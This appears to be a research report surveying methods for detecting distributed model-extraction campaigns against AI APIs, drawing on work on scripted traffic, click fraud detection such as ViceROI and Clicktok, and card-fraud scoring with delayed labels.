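More elaborate methods look for unusual combinations of features. An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features, and gives a high score to any case that ends up alone after only a few splits. eQualitie's *Using Machine Learning to Identify Cyber Attacks* describes one trained on all the traffic to a group of Vietnamese websites during a normal two-week period. The features included the size of requests and the share of them that went to different pages. This approach needs a period that the analyst can assume is mostly clean.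 If extraction has gone on since late 2024, as the US agencies allege, a provider may not have such a period, and a model trained on contaminated traffic will score some of the campaign as normal.

### Why limits per account miss a spread campaign

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Even if each account sent all its requests within a month, it would average only about 22 a day. A developer testing a chatbot can easily send that many in a morning, so a per-account cap low enough to stop the campaign would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

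A campaign's total capacity is the number of accounts multiplied by the cap on each. If the provider halves the cap, the operator can double the accounts to restore that capacity, while an honest customer with one account loses half of theirs. Caps still make a campaign more expensive, since accounts cost something to create or buy.

The same arithmetic limits per-account scores. If campaign queries differ slightly from ordinary ones on average, the statistical evidence against an account grows with the square root of the number of queries it sends. Spreading a campaign evenly over 24,000 accounts therefore makes the evidence against each one about 155 times weaker than if one account had sent every query.

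Criminals also stayed below conventional rate limits when they tried stolen passwords against a North American bank in April 2024, according to Lyons and Gao, who work for the security company Akamai. In its first phase, the attack averaged 0.5 requests per second and never exceeded 1.3. Lyons and Gao say that Akamai's products stopped this and the later waves by analysing behaviour as well as volume. Their account is partly an advertisement, and they don't report how many real customers the products blocked.

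### The signals in the US advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to watch for disproportionate subscription use, new accounts that start at their maximum, and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns". CyberInsider reports that the advisory also lists round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several network addresses. A campaign could plausibly produce each of these signs, but so could some honest customers.

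| Signal | Why a campaign might show it | Honest customers who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| High usage for the subscription | A team or relay shares one flat-rate plan | A programmer who runs coding agents all day |
| Maximum usage from a new account | The operator is replacing a banned account | A company that has moved working software from another provider |
| Enterprise-scale throughput on a consumer plan | A relay combines many people's requests | A start-up that has outgrown its plan |
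| Activity around the clock | A script is working through a list of prompts | A monitoring service, or an app with users in many time zones |
| One account at many addresses | The operator has resold or shared access | Software that runs on many cloud machines |

The first signal is probably the most useful, because a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee has a reason to use as much as possible, and a relay can profit from the gap between the fee and the value of that usage. It means little for customers who pay by the token, since their payments rise with their usage. A campaign that uses enough accounts may trigger none of these signals. In the July activity at OpenAI, accounts averaged about two requests per day.

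According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the tactics the agencies describe also include "centralized request routing infrastructure" and systematic optimisation of quotas and costs. Software of this kind decides which account sends each request, so the provider has to examine many accounts together to find its effects.

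### Finding scripted traffic without labels

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has worked on how to do this when nobody knows which requests are abusive. The starting point is an equation in slides by Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, about password guessing. If a share α of the traffic is clean, then for any value x of some feature, such as the browser or the country:

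Observed(x) = α · Clean(x) + (1 − α) · Abuse(x)

Here Observed(x) is the share of all traffic with value x, while Clean(x) and Abuse(x) are its shares of the clean and abusive traffic. The odds that a request with value x is abusive are (Observed(x) − α · Clean(x)) divided by α · Clean(x). The server can measure Observed(x) directly. If it could also learn α and Clean(x), it could calculate these odds without having to describe the abuse, which attackers keep changing.

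*Automated Detection of Automated Traffic* (Herley, 2022) proposes a way to learn what clean traffic looks like. The method sorts requests into bins by a feature such as the browser. Attackers probably won't imitate every browser, so some bins may contain no abuse. Those bins show how any other feature is distributed in clean traffic, provided the two features are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

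Suppose honest people use all browsers at the same hours, and a browser with no scripted traffic gets one request at night for every nine in the daytime. Another browser gets 60 requests in the daytime and 40 at night. If all 60 daytime requests come from honest people, about 7 of the night requests should too, leaving a surplus of about 33. The odds that any given night request comes from a script are then roughly five to one.

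Herley's algorithm searches for unattacked bins and builds a classifier from them. It assumes only that the features are independent in clean traffic, that some bins are unattacked, and that the abuse doesn't precisely match the clean distributions. Herley tested it on 3 million requests to a web server and on 5.1 million Twitter accounts. On both, it easily outperformed other methods that need no labels, such as Isolation Forests. On the Twitter data, it did about as well as Botometer, a tool made specifically to recognise Twitter bots.

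*Method And Apparatus To Detect Scripted Network Traffic*, a related patent application filed in 2020 by Microsoft, Herley, Tu and colleagues, describes turning such independence relationships into a table of rules that a system can apply in real time.

### Estimating how much of the traffic is scripted

In *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, Herley (2026) estimates the share α without having to decide which individual requests are clean. The method again requires two features that are independent in clean traffic. In Herley's example, the geographic mix of visitors stays the same over time.

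Suppose a service gets 40 requests from country A and 10 from country B in one week, then 40 from A and 30 from B the next. If honest traffic has the same mix of countries in both weeks, at most 100 of the 120 requests (83%) can be honest, with 40 from A and 10 from B each week. At least 20 requests must have come from something else.

A table in which the two features are independent has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. To find the upper limit on clean traffic, Herley gives an efficient method for finding the rank-one table that maximises a simple objective. Real counts vary by chance, so even a sample of perfectly clean traffic will never have exactly rank one. Herley therefore derives confidence intervals to make sure the result is an upper limit.

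After checking the method on simulated data, Herley applied it to the followers of Twitter accounts. He estimated that bots made up more than 90% of the followers of accounts with large followings that were for sale in an open marketplace, and less than 20% for several academic conferences and well-known researchers. The method also gave accurate results on populations that he had mixed in known proportions.

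Neither test involved a model API, where almost all traffic is scripted. The idea of separating ordinary customers from an unexplained surplus might still apply there. A provider can rarely know how many campaigns it has missed, and an estimate of the surplus would give it some indication of the size of the problem. But it is hard to find features that are independent among business customers. If a popular app launches in country B in the second week, the method will count its users as surplus. The method can also miss a relay that forwards real people's questions, because the relay's traffic may have much the same mix as everyone else's.

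### What a dispatcher leaves in the log

Another approach is to look for accounts whose activity appears coordinated. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) does this using only the times when each request arrived and the model's answer finished. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who published the code and request logs and recorded 68 predictions before the tests, 52 of which held. But Khilar also wrote all the simulated campaigns that the method had to find, so someone else needs to confirm the results.

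A campaign's client software usually consists of several workers, which are copies of a program that send requests at the same time. Most workers wait for a complete answer before sending another request. The campaign generally has many more API keys than workers. A piece of code that Khilar calls the dispatcher chooses a key for each request. It may pick one at random, go through the keys in order, or choose the least busy key.

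Suppose eight workers share 40 keys, with at most eight keys having a request in progress at any moment. When a worker receives an answer on one key, it soon sends another request, usually on a different key, so one key becomes active soon after another goes idle. Forty unrelated customers don't show this pattern, because one customer's pause doesn't cause another to begin. Sometimes many of them are busy at once, and sometimes hardly any are.

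Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio, R. Let X_i be the number of requests in progress on key i, and N the total over all the keys. Then:

R = Var(N) / (Var(X_1) + Var(X_2) + … + Var(X_M))

Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates, and M is the number of keys. If the keys are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so R is 1. If the keys take turns, their fluctuations partly cancel and R is below 1. R is above 1 if the keys tend to be busy at the same time.

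If each worker is busy a share p of the time and picks among M keys at random, R is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With eight workers busy 80% of the time and 40 keys, this is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. The total then has about a fifth of the variance that 40 independent customers would produce. The provider can see this without reading any prompts, so it doesn't matter whether they look innocent.

If a dispatcher's workers all take the next key from one shared list, neighbouring keys tend to be busy together, and the activity moves along the list. The provider can reconstruct the list's order from this pattern. A relay that forwards its customers' requests as they arrive doesn't wait for answers, so R stays near 1, but the same pattern still appears if the relay goes through its accounts in a fixed order.

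The provider can also estimate how many workers there are. If a group of keys starts two requests per second, and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and pause before its next request, eight workers must be running. For workers that were always busy, Khilar's estimates in two laboratory runs were within 0.4 of the true number.

Rate limits may also help reveal which accounts belong together, even when they fail to stop a campaign. When Khilar's test server refused a request because a key had used up its quota, some clients switched to another key. Requests on the second key started within 0.3 seconds of the refusal far more often than that key's usual rate would predict.

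### From a few known accounts to the rest

These traces were most successful at extending an existing investigation, for example when a content filter or a payment check has already identified some of a campaign's accounts. Khilar calls these accounts the seed. The method scores every other account on whether it is busy when the seed is idle, whether its requests start within a second of an answer finishing on a seed account (or the reverse), and whether it is busy at the same moments as the seed. To choose among these scores without labels, it sets aside each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks that account highest.

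Khilar reports an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The results come from a laboratory test with 742 keys. The seed was 20% of the group, and the method had 20 minutes of data.

| How the client chooses a key | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random for each request | 0.92–0.95 |
| By a fixed rule that ties each task to a key | 0.94 |
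| Two keys at once, keeping the first answer | 0.98 |
| At random, in a legitimate company with 10 keys | 1.00 |
| In order, from one shared list | 0.72 |

The last type ranks poorly because a key's activity is related mainly to its neighbours' activity on the list, and the seed may not include those neighbours. Some other dispatchers also scored well below 0.9, and the ranking for one was no better than chance.

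Khilar then tried the method on a public record of real traffic from Chutes, a platform that hosts AI models. The record contains no known campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones to three hours of traffic, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. The first four campaign types in the table again scored between 0.94 and 1.00. This is the paper's strongest result because the unrelated accounts were real and Khilar had finalized the code before looking at the data from two of the three hours.

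A high AUC can still leave an investigator with many innocent accounts to review. At an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a campaign account. That is about 150 accounts in the largest Chutes hour, but 5,000 on a service with 100,000 active accounts. In an earlier laboratory run, the group that chose keys at random had an AUC of 0.97. Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the group contained, and only 72% of them belonged to it.

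The seed matters too, since the AUC falls by 0.05 to 0.15 if half of the seed accounts are unrelated. Speed is less of a problem, because the rankings were already fairly good after ten minutes, and Khilar cites Anthropic's statement that it often bans distillation accounts within two hours after they start a campaign.

### Searching with no starting point

A provider would also like to find campaigns that no other alarm has noticed. Khilar tested a blind search that compares the activity of all accounts and looks for the wave that a shared list creates. Among 3,000 accounts there are about 4.5 million pairs, and some of them will look related by chance. Watching for longer reduces these coincidences. The approximate time needed is:

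T = κ² · N · τ / θ²

N is the number of active accounts, τ is how long an account's activity stays related to its recent past, and θ is the strength of the wave. The factor κ corrects for differences between accounts, and Khilar had to measure it. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the time, while doubling the wave's strength cuts the time to a quarter.

In the laboratory, later versions of the search recovered a whole group of 40 keys without including any simulated ordinary users. On the Chutes traffic, it did not find the hidden group in any of the three hours. Khilar also tried it against smaller backgrounds of 500 real accounts, where the formula predicted success within 20 to 24 minutes. After a full hour, it had recovered one of two groups in the first period and none in the other two periods.

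Real accounts varied more than the simulated ones, and their activity stayed correlated with its own past for longer. The formula gives 3.4 hours to find a strong wave among 100,000 accounts with the laboratory values, but about 33 hours with the values from production traffic. The operator would also have to keep using the same accounts in the same way for that whole time.

The search did find a group that Khilar hadn't planted. In one hour, 46 real accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If a dispatcher had assigned those requests at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. A program that goes through a list in order produces nearly equal counts, and the timing also fits that explanation. After seeing the first results, Khilar ran a second search restricted to busier accounts and found a similar group of 56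 in another hour. Khilar can't tell who runs either group, or whether they are doing anything wrong.

### The company that looks like a campaign

The main weakness of timing evidence is that timestamps don't show what a customer wants the answers for. The legitimate company in Khilar's test spread one queue of work over several keys, just as a campaign does, and the classifier treated it exactly like a campaign. The company was also the easiest group to trace from a seed.

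A provider already knows which keys belong to the same billing organisation, so it can disregard many such cases. The difficult ones involve separate accounts, such as those at resellers and aggregators. If there are ten honest groups of this kind for every campaign, only about one in eleven alarms from a blind search will be a campaign, even if the search never groups unrelated customers. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to extend an existing extraction alarm to other accounts, or to help people decide what to investigate, but not to close accounts automatically.

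A provider can run an experiment to get more reliable evidence that two accounts share a client. For each request on one account, it secretly tosses a coin, and on heads it delays the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If requests on a second account then tend to start later after heads than after tails, something must connect the two accounts. Because the provider tossed the coins itself, it can calculate exactly how likely such a difference would be by chance. In the laboratory, this method linked separate halves of the same group in most cases where workers regularly changed keys. Delaying half the answers by 150 milliseconds adds about 76 milliseconds on average, and Khilar suggests doing this only to accounts already under suspicion. But the experiment was easier to defeat than the passive measurements, and it also flags legitimate companies.

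Khilar proves that if a campaign's timestamps follow the same statistical pattern as those of unrelated honest customers, no timing test can flag the campaign more often than it falsely flags those customers.

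## What did advertising networks learn about clicks that look genuine?

Neither the timestamp of a customer's request nor a click on an ad shows the person's motive. Advertising networks have faced this problem since they began charging by the click. Advertisers bid to show their ads beside the results for certain search terms or on certain kinds of web page, and the network chooses which ads appear. Website owners who carry the network's ads are called publishers.

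*The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (Tuzhilin, 2006) describes an accounting firm that will pay up to $10 per click on ads shown for the search "tax return", with a daily budget of $100. A rival could use up that budget with about ten clicks. The firm's ad would then disappear for the day, while the rival's own ad moved up the page and perhaps became cheaper. Tuzhilin thought publishers who inflate their own income were a more serious problem for Google, particularly small sites that had signed up online.

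The network also makes money from any false click it fails to recognise. Until March 2005, Google charged advertisers twice when someone double-clicked on an ad out of habit. Dropping the second charge cost it a "noticeable" amount of revenue, and Tuzhilin couldn't see why the change had taken so long. He still thought that Google had more to lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. API providers face a similar conflict, because they earn revenue when someone pays for the queries used in an extraction campaign.

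### A definition that depends on intent

Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, wrote the report as part of a class-action settlement. According to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*, Google and the plaintiffs had settled for $90 million and agreed to let an outside expert examine the company's detection methods. Tuzhilin visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen employees and read internal documents.

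Google defined invalid clicks as those generated by prohibited means to inflate the count. A click that leads to a purchase is probably genuine, and a click from known bot software isn't. Other clicks are harder to judge. If someone clicks on an ad, leaves, and soon clicks again, perhaps to check that they missed nothing, the second click's validity depends on their intent. Networks also need a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for double-clicks, because two clicks a quarter of a second apart are probably a habit, while two clicks ten seconds apart may come from a shopper comparing products.

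A network therefore has to replace the definition with working rules. It can flag large departures from normal behaviour, have experts write conditions that mark a click as invalid, or train a statistical model on past clicks it knows to be valid or invalid. Google mainly used the first two approaches. It treated a click as invalid if one of its rules caught it, whatever the person had intended.

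Google couldn't publish these rules in full, because fraudsters would have adjusted their clicks to pass them. It told advertisers how many invalid clicks it had found each day, but not which ones, so they couldn't check why they had paid for a particular click. Tuzhilin called this combination of an unusable definition and secret rules the "Fundamental Problem" of charging by the click. He thought independent auditors could help, but they wouldn't have a usable definition either.

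A model provider has much the same difficulty. A request for a worked solution to a calculus problem may come from a student, a tutoring company or a lab assembling training data, and the wording could be identical. Whether it is extraction depends on what someone later does with the answer, on a computer that the provider can't see. If the request comes through a relay that saves answers, even knowing the writer's intentions wouldn't show whether it is extraction. Secrecy also left outsiders in much the same position as Google's advertisers when OpenAI declined to share technical evidence about Moonshot "for security reasons".

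Google couldn't calculate its filters' error rates because it didn't know which clicks were truly invalid. Its staff instead offered indirect evidence, such as the finding that only 2% to 3% of the clicks one new filter caught had escaped the existing filters. Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable", but said that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist. The overlap between filters is especially hard to interpret because filters designed by the same team in response to the same past attacks may catch the same clicks and still miss an unfamiliar attack.

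Most of the filters were also surprisingly simple. Tuzhilin hypothesized, without giving data, that they worked because a few crude methods produced most invalid clicks and more ingenious attacks were rare. If he was right, a filter could catch most fraud and still be of little use against the capable, well-funded operators that model providers worry about most.

### Publishers that earn too much per visitor

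By 2013, some click fraud was much harder to recognise. TDL4, a network of infected computers, used real browsers and clicked only once per address per day, when the computer's owner was active. In *ViceROI*, Dave, Guha and Zhang (2013) looked for something that fraudsters couldn't change without damaging their own business. They reasoned that a fraudulent publisher must expect to earn more than it could honestly, because otherwise fraud wouldn't be worth the risk of getting caught.

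An advertising network can't see a publisher's costs, but it knows how much it pays for each visitor's clicks. ViceROI therefore compares publishers by their revenue per user. It adds up the revenue from each user's clicks on a publisher's site and takes the logarithm, because the amounts vary widely. It then sorts the results and takes 100 evenly spaced values, from the least lucrative users to the most, as the publisher's profile. The baseline is the average profile of about ten publishers that the network trusts.

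If q_i is the publisher's value at position i and b_i is the baseline value, then:

Score = |q_1 − b_1| + |q_2 − b_2| + … + |q_100 − b_100|

ViceROI flags the publisher if the score exceeds 100τ, where τ is the average difference the network will tolerate. It also records which parts of the profile differ by more than τ. The network can choose not to charge for clicks from users in those parts while still paying for the rest. This helps when a publisher mixes genuine visitors with false ones. To choose τ, the network tries different values on labelled data and keeps the one that flags the most clicks without exceeding a set false-positive rate.

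Dave and colleagues tested ViceROI on millions of clicks that a large advertising network recorded over three weeks in January 2013. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which the network was willing to accept, ViceROI had a recall of 23.6% and a precision of 88.3%. These figures imply that about 14% of the cases were fraudulent.

Although ViceROI's recall was only 23.6%, just one of the network's nearly one hundred existing filters offered a better combination of clicks caught and false positives, and that filter targeted a single attack from a particular range of addresses. ViceROI caught at least six kinds of fraud, including clicks from TDL4 and from a more aggressive botnet. The researchers investigated around a hundred of the flagged websites by hand and found no obvious mistakes. A colleague of Dave's told UC San Diego that a major advertising network had put the approach into use, with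 "an immediate major impact".

Several of these schemes relied on real people. For instance, some browser toolbars replaced a user's search results with a page of ads that looked like search results. A test for automation would have missed this, but the publisher still earned an unusual amount from each user.

The researchers also simulated ways that fraudsters might adapt. When a fraudulent publisher added honestly acquired visitors, ViceROI kept flagging it until those visitors made up about half of its users. An operator could spread the same clicks over more infected computers, but it needed about 100 times as many to reach the threshold, which Dave and colleagues estimate would cut profits by up to 99%. Evading the test was therefore expensive even for someone who knew exactly how it worked, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the fraud would still be worthwhile.

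### Ads that nobody should click

Another approach is to give suspects a chance to do something an honest person wouldn't. Haddadi (2010), in *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, proposed mixing deliberately irrelevant ads with ordinary ones. Some bluff ads reach the usual audience but have unrelated text, while others have sensible text but go to the wrong people. A person will generally ignore them, but a program that clicks on ads may click on them anyway. The network treats a user as suspicious if their ratio of clicks on bluff ads to clicks on real ones is unusually high.

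Haddadi's test was too small to show much. It used Google search ads aimed at British women interested in travelling to Asia, with a bluff ad about internet routing. Over three weeks, the real ad received two clicks from 264 views, and the bluff ad none from 140. If people had been equally likely to click on either ad, the bluff ad would still have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no clicks. Haddadi presented the idea as a way to make fraud harder, not as a complete defence. It also means that honest users see worse ads.

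Dave and colleagues later used bluff ads on a much larger scale to improve their labels. They needed independent evidence because ViceROI had flagged many publishers that the network's own system classified as honest. The nonsense ads appeared 4.3 million times and received about 7,000 clicks. Some of the clicks may have come from curious or careless people, but a publisher whose visitors repeatedly click on nonsense ads deserves investigation.

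Some of the clicks led to a page with a nonsense form that asked for details such as a "mobile pen number". In 26 days, 734 users submitted it. Two publishers with links to the same malware accounted for 422 of the submissions. The malware waited a random 60 to 160 seconds and then submitted the form blank. This was meant to look like a sign-up, because networks pay less to publishers whose visitors never sign up or buy anything. A purchase is much better evidence than a sign-up, since faking a purchase costs money.

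Bluff ads depend on the network choosing what a visitor sees. An API provider only answers the prompts its customers choose. It could put something odd in those answers and watch for a reaction, but honest customers would receive it too.

### Clicks that repeat someone else's

Some fraudsters replay clicks made by real people. For example, a flashlight app may secretly record when its users click on ads and later replay those clicks from other phones that have the app. The replayed clicks look human because a person made the originals. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) estimates that an operator can cover its costs with only three to five false clicks a day from each device, which is too few to trigger a limit.

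Clicktok looks for the copying itself. People click at irregular times, so two people are unlikely to produce the same sequence of gaps by chance. The system counts each device's clicks in five-minute intervals and puts the counts in a table, O, with a row for each device and a column for each interval. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

O ≈ H × W

One of the smaller tables contains a limited set of timing patterns, and the other shows how strongly each pattern appears in the data. Clicktok treats clicks as copied if they fit a pattern that occurs repeatedly. It averages over neighbouring intervals so it can still match a copy whose timing is off by up to an hour. The method assumes that less than half of the traffic is fraudulent.

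In an active version of the defence, a script in the user's browser generates a sequence of bait clicks, which the network ignores. Malware on the device can't distinguish them from the user's own clicks, so it copies both. When the sequence appears again, the network identifies the new clicks as false.

Nagaraja and Shah recorded 217 million ad clicks on a university network between 2015 and 2017. They filtered the traffic and then passed it through a test system running malicious apps and click malware, so they knew which clicks were false. The table compares their results with ViceROI's. The last two columns show each method's calculated precision at two base rates.

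| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 10% of cases are fraudulent | Precision if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViceROI | 23.6% | 0.5% | 84% | 5% |
| Clicktok, looking for copied timing | about 81% | 0.11% | 99% | 42% |
| Clicktok with bait clicks | 95% | at most 0.003% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to ViceROI, which had to find real fraud using incomplete labels, while Clicktok supplied its own fraud. People on a university campus may also click differently from the general public. Still, the last row shows the advantage of bait. An honest person would almost never produce the planted sequence by accident, so a match is convincing even when fraud is rare.

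Copied timing would be a poor signal at a model API. Many companies schedule jobs for midnight or the start of the hour, so unrelated accounts will often show similar patterns. Bait seems more promising, although this is an inference from the advertising work and nobody appears to have tested it on model traffic. A provider could buy access from a suspected relay, send distinctive prompts through it and see which accounts they arrived from. Each match would be strong evidence that the account forwards other people's requests, and the provider could use the matched accounts as the seed for Khilar's timing method. A match wouldn't show whether anyone was keeping the answers to train a model.

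The provider could also look for copies of data it issued. In one method that OpenAI disclosed, operators moved blocks of encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. If the provider records which conversation each block belongs to, it can detect when a block appears in a different one. A developer might occasionally cause this by copying a conversation, but hundreds of accounts exchanging blocks would be much harder to explain.

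### How well do commercial filters work?

Research results don't show how well an advertiser's money is protected in practice. Dave and colleagues cite their own 2012 study, in which major advertising networks missed attacks responsible for an estimated 10% to 25% of the clicks. Many advertisers now also pay verification companies, such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), to keep their ads away from bots.

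*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025), by Adalytics, a research firm that works for advertisers, examined what happened when bots visited pages with ads. It used records from three web crawlers that visit sites for harmless reasons such as research and security. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years. Every visitor in them was a bot, so any label of "human" was wrong.

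Some of the bots identified themselves in their headers and connected from known data centres, but an IAS tool still labelled 17% of their page views in the sample as human. For bots that didn't identify themselves, the tool labelled 77% of page views as human. It sometimes labelled the same page view as both human and bot. In other cases, it correctly recognised a bot, but the page showed the bot ads from advertisers who also appeared to be using IAS. Adalytics also found US Navy ads that had gone to self-declared bots, even though the ads' code referred to a DoubleVerify bot-avoidance service.

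AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* draws on interviews with more than a dozen industry sources, most of whom wanted to remain anonymous. All agreed that bots like these are among the easiest to detect. Advertisers don't necessarily pay for ads shown to bots, because sellers can remove them from the bill afterwards, but Adalytics says invoices and logs suggested that some advertisers had paid. Its sample contained no human visitors, so it can't show how often the filters mistake people for bots.

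DoubleVerify's own figures look much better. PPC Land's *DoubleVerify* reports that the company measured a fraud rate of 0.9% on North American desktop computers, down 48% in a year. This rate counts only the traffic that DoubleVerify recognised as fraudulent, so it could be low because there was little fraud or because the company missed it. Its laboratory found that AI bots produced 15% of clicks in unprotected campaigns. Not all of those bots were meant to commit fraud, and DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in showing that unprotected campaigns do badly.

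Bots from legitimate AI companies also complicate these figures. DoubleVerify (2025) reported that general invalid traffic, the kind that routine checks can identify, rose by 86% year on year in the second half of 2024. It linked 16% of this traffic to crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Advertisers don't want to pay for visits from these crawlers, even though the crawlers aren't designed to defraud them.

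The Adalytics findings suggest that using a signal can be as difficult as detecting it. One company may recognise a bot while another sells the ad, and the information has to reach the seller in the fraction of a second before the ad appears. An API provider could have the same trouble when a payment company or cloud platform has information about an account that would change how the provider interprets the account's requests.

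### What could an economic test measure at a model API?

Sales eventually give advertisers some evidence of whether the clicks they paid for were genuine. If a publisher sends thousands of visitors and none of them buys anything, the advertiser has reason to complain. But sales may come much later, and many advertisers don't share their sales data with the network, so Google's filters didn't use such data when Tuzhilin examined them. Google could still roughly check the system as a whole by comparing sales per advertising dollar on its partners' sites and on its own.

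A model provider has no equivalent check, because it doesn't see what customers do with its answers. Even if a rival later releases a suspiciously similar model, the similarity doesn't show which accounts supplied the data.

ViceROI doesn't need sales data to flag a publisher, so it might seem better suited to an API. Nobody appears to have published a version for model access, but we can infer roughly what it would measure. An advertising network knows how much each publisher earns because it pays them. An API provider can't see what its customers earn, but it can compare what an account pays with what its usage would cost at the standard price per token.

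This ratio would measure the disproportionate subscription use that the US agencies warn about. Suppose a typical subscriber uses $50 worth of tokens a month, while a relay gets $500 worth out of each subscription. To look typical, the relay would have to buy ten times as many subscriptions for the same number of answers. As with ViceROI, the operator could avoid detection only by giving up most of its advantage.

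Since a single heavy user may be honest, the provider would also need to compare groups of accounts, such as those that share a payment method or reseller. It could calculate a usage profile for each group, with verified customers as the baseline. An ordinary group should contain a few heavy users and many light ones. A group in which nearly every account is close to its limit is more suspicious, although a company whose programmers all run coding agents might look the same.

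The test would reveal little about accounts that pay by the token, and splitting their traffic among more accounts doesn't raise the price of an answer. A relay also doesn't need a discount if its customers can't buy directly from the provider, since it may be able to pay the standard price and charge them more.

ViceROI assumes that a fraudulent publisher needs extra profit to justify the risk, because it could run an honest website instead. That assumption may not hold for a lab that collects answers for itself. A lab that can't legally buy access has no honest alternative and may be willing to pay full price for every answer, in which case it would look like any other good customer in the provider's accounts.

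## How do card issuers score fraud with few and late labels?

Unlike advertising networks and model providers, card issuers can learn about fraud they missed when customers dispute payments. The bank can then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The labels issuers get from disputes are still scarce, late and skewed, and many researchers have worked on handling these problems.

### From the payment to the chargeback

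In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe a system with five layers of control, based on the one their industrial partner used every day. When a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $400 phone online, a server first checks that the card is active, has enough money and is within its spending limit. Blocking rules then refuse clearly fraudulent payments. Investigators write these rules by hand and keep them simple so that they run almost instantly and very rarely stop an honest customer.

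If the payment passes, the company authorises it but keeps examining it. The raw record contains little more than the card, merchant, amount, date and time, so the system adds features from the cardholder's history. These include average weekly spending, the location of the last purchase, and velocity features such as the number of payments that day. A $400 phone is an ordinary purchase, but it may stand out on a card normally used for groceries.

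The next two layers turn these features into a score. Investigators write scoring rules. For example, a rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. It can use many features at once, so it may find combinations that no investigator has thought of.

Investigators call cardholders about the riskiest payments. If a cardholder didn't make the purchase, the investigator blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. Each answer becomes a label. But investigators can make only so many calls a day, so the company often learns about a stolen card only when its owner reads a statement. If a payment goes undisputed for long enough, the company counts it as legitimate.

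The classifier in this design examines payments that the company has already authorised. The payment company Ant International now runs its model before deciding whether to authorise a payment (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*). The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Retrieving the user, card and device histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes 47 on average.

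### Few frauds and late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had records of more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. With this class imbalance, a classifier that labelled every payment legitimate would be right about 99.8% of the time but catch no fraud. The researchers therefore trained theirs on balanced samples, which contained all the frauds and a small random selection of legitimate payments. They built 100 decision trees, each with a different selection, so that together the trees used more of the legitimate payments.

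Balancing the training data distorts the probabilities. If the data include every fraud but only one in 500 legitimate payments, the odds of fraud will look 500 times higher than they are. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to real odds of 9 to 500, a probability of about 1.8%. The scores can still rank payments by risk, but a company that needs real probabilities has to correct them.

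The labels also arrive slowly. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for payments that Ant handled in April and May 2026. About 66% of the fraud labels arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 135. These figures leave out labels that arrived after 26 October, so the true delays may be slightly longer.

A company that wants to know how well a new model works may therefore have to wait months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more. Some tools estimate a model's performance without labels, using the probabilities it outputs. But when fraud changes, which is when the company most needs a warning, those probabilities become less accurate and the estimates tend to be too high.

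### Labels that depend on the detector

Late labels aren't necessarily misleading. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the delay and the choice of labelled cases are unrelated to the model's decisions and the true answers, an estimate based on those cases is only out of date. The estimate becomes biased if the model's decisions or the true answers affect which labels arrive.

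Both kinds of dependence occur in card fraud. Investigators mostly label payments that the system has already flagged as suspicious. If the system declines a payment, no chargeback can follow, so the company may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how to train a classifier under these conditions. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a week. They trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the late labels, then averaged their probabilities, instead of taking the obvious approach of pooling the labels. The table shows the results for 54.8 million payments from 2014 and 2015.

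| Labels used for training | Share of checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both, pooled | 25% | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 37% | 0.94 |
| Every label from the past week, which no company would have | 30% | 0.96 |

Pooling the labels wasted those from investigators because late labels vastly outnumbered them. Investigators found about 37 fraudulent cards a day with separate classifiers, compared with 25 when the labels were pooled. Separate classifiers also did better when the researchers assumed a delay of 15 days.

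The method in the last row has the highest AUC but finds fewer fraudulent cards than the separate classifiers. AUC measures how well a method ranks all payments, including the millions that no investigator will look at. Although the investigators' labels are a poor sample of ordinary payments, they are a good sample of the suspicious ones, which the classifier has to separate into fraudulent and genuine.

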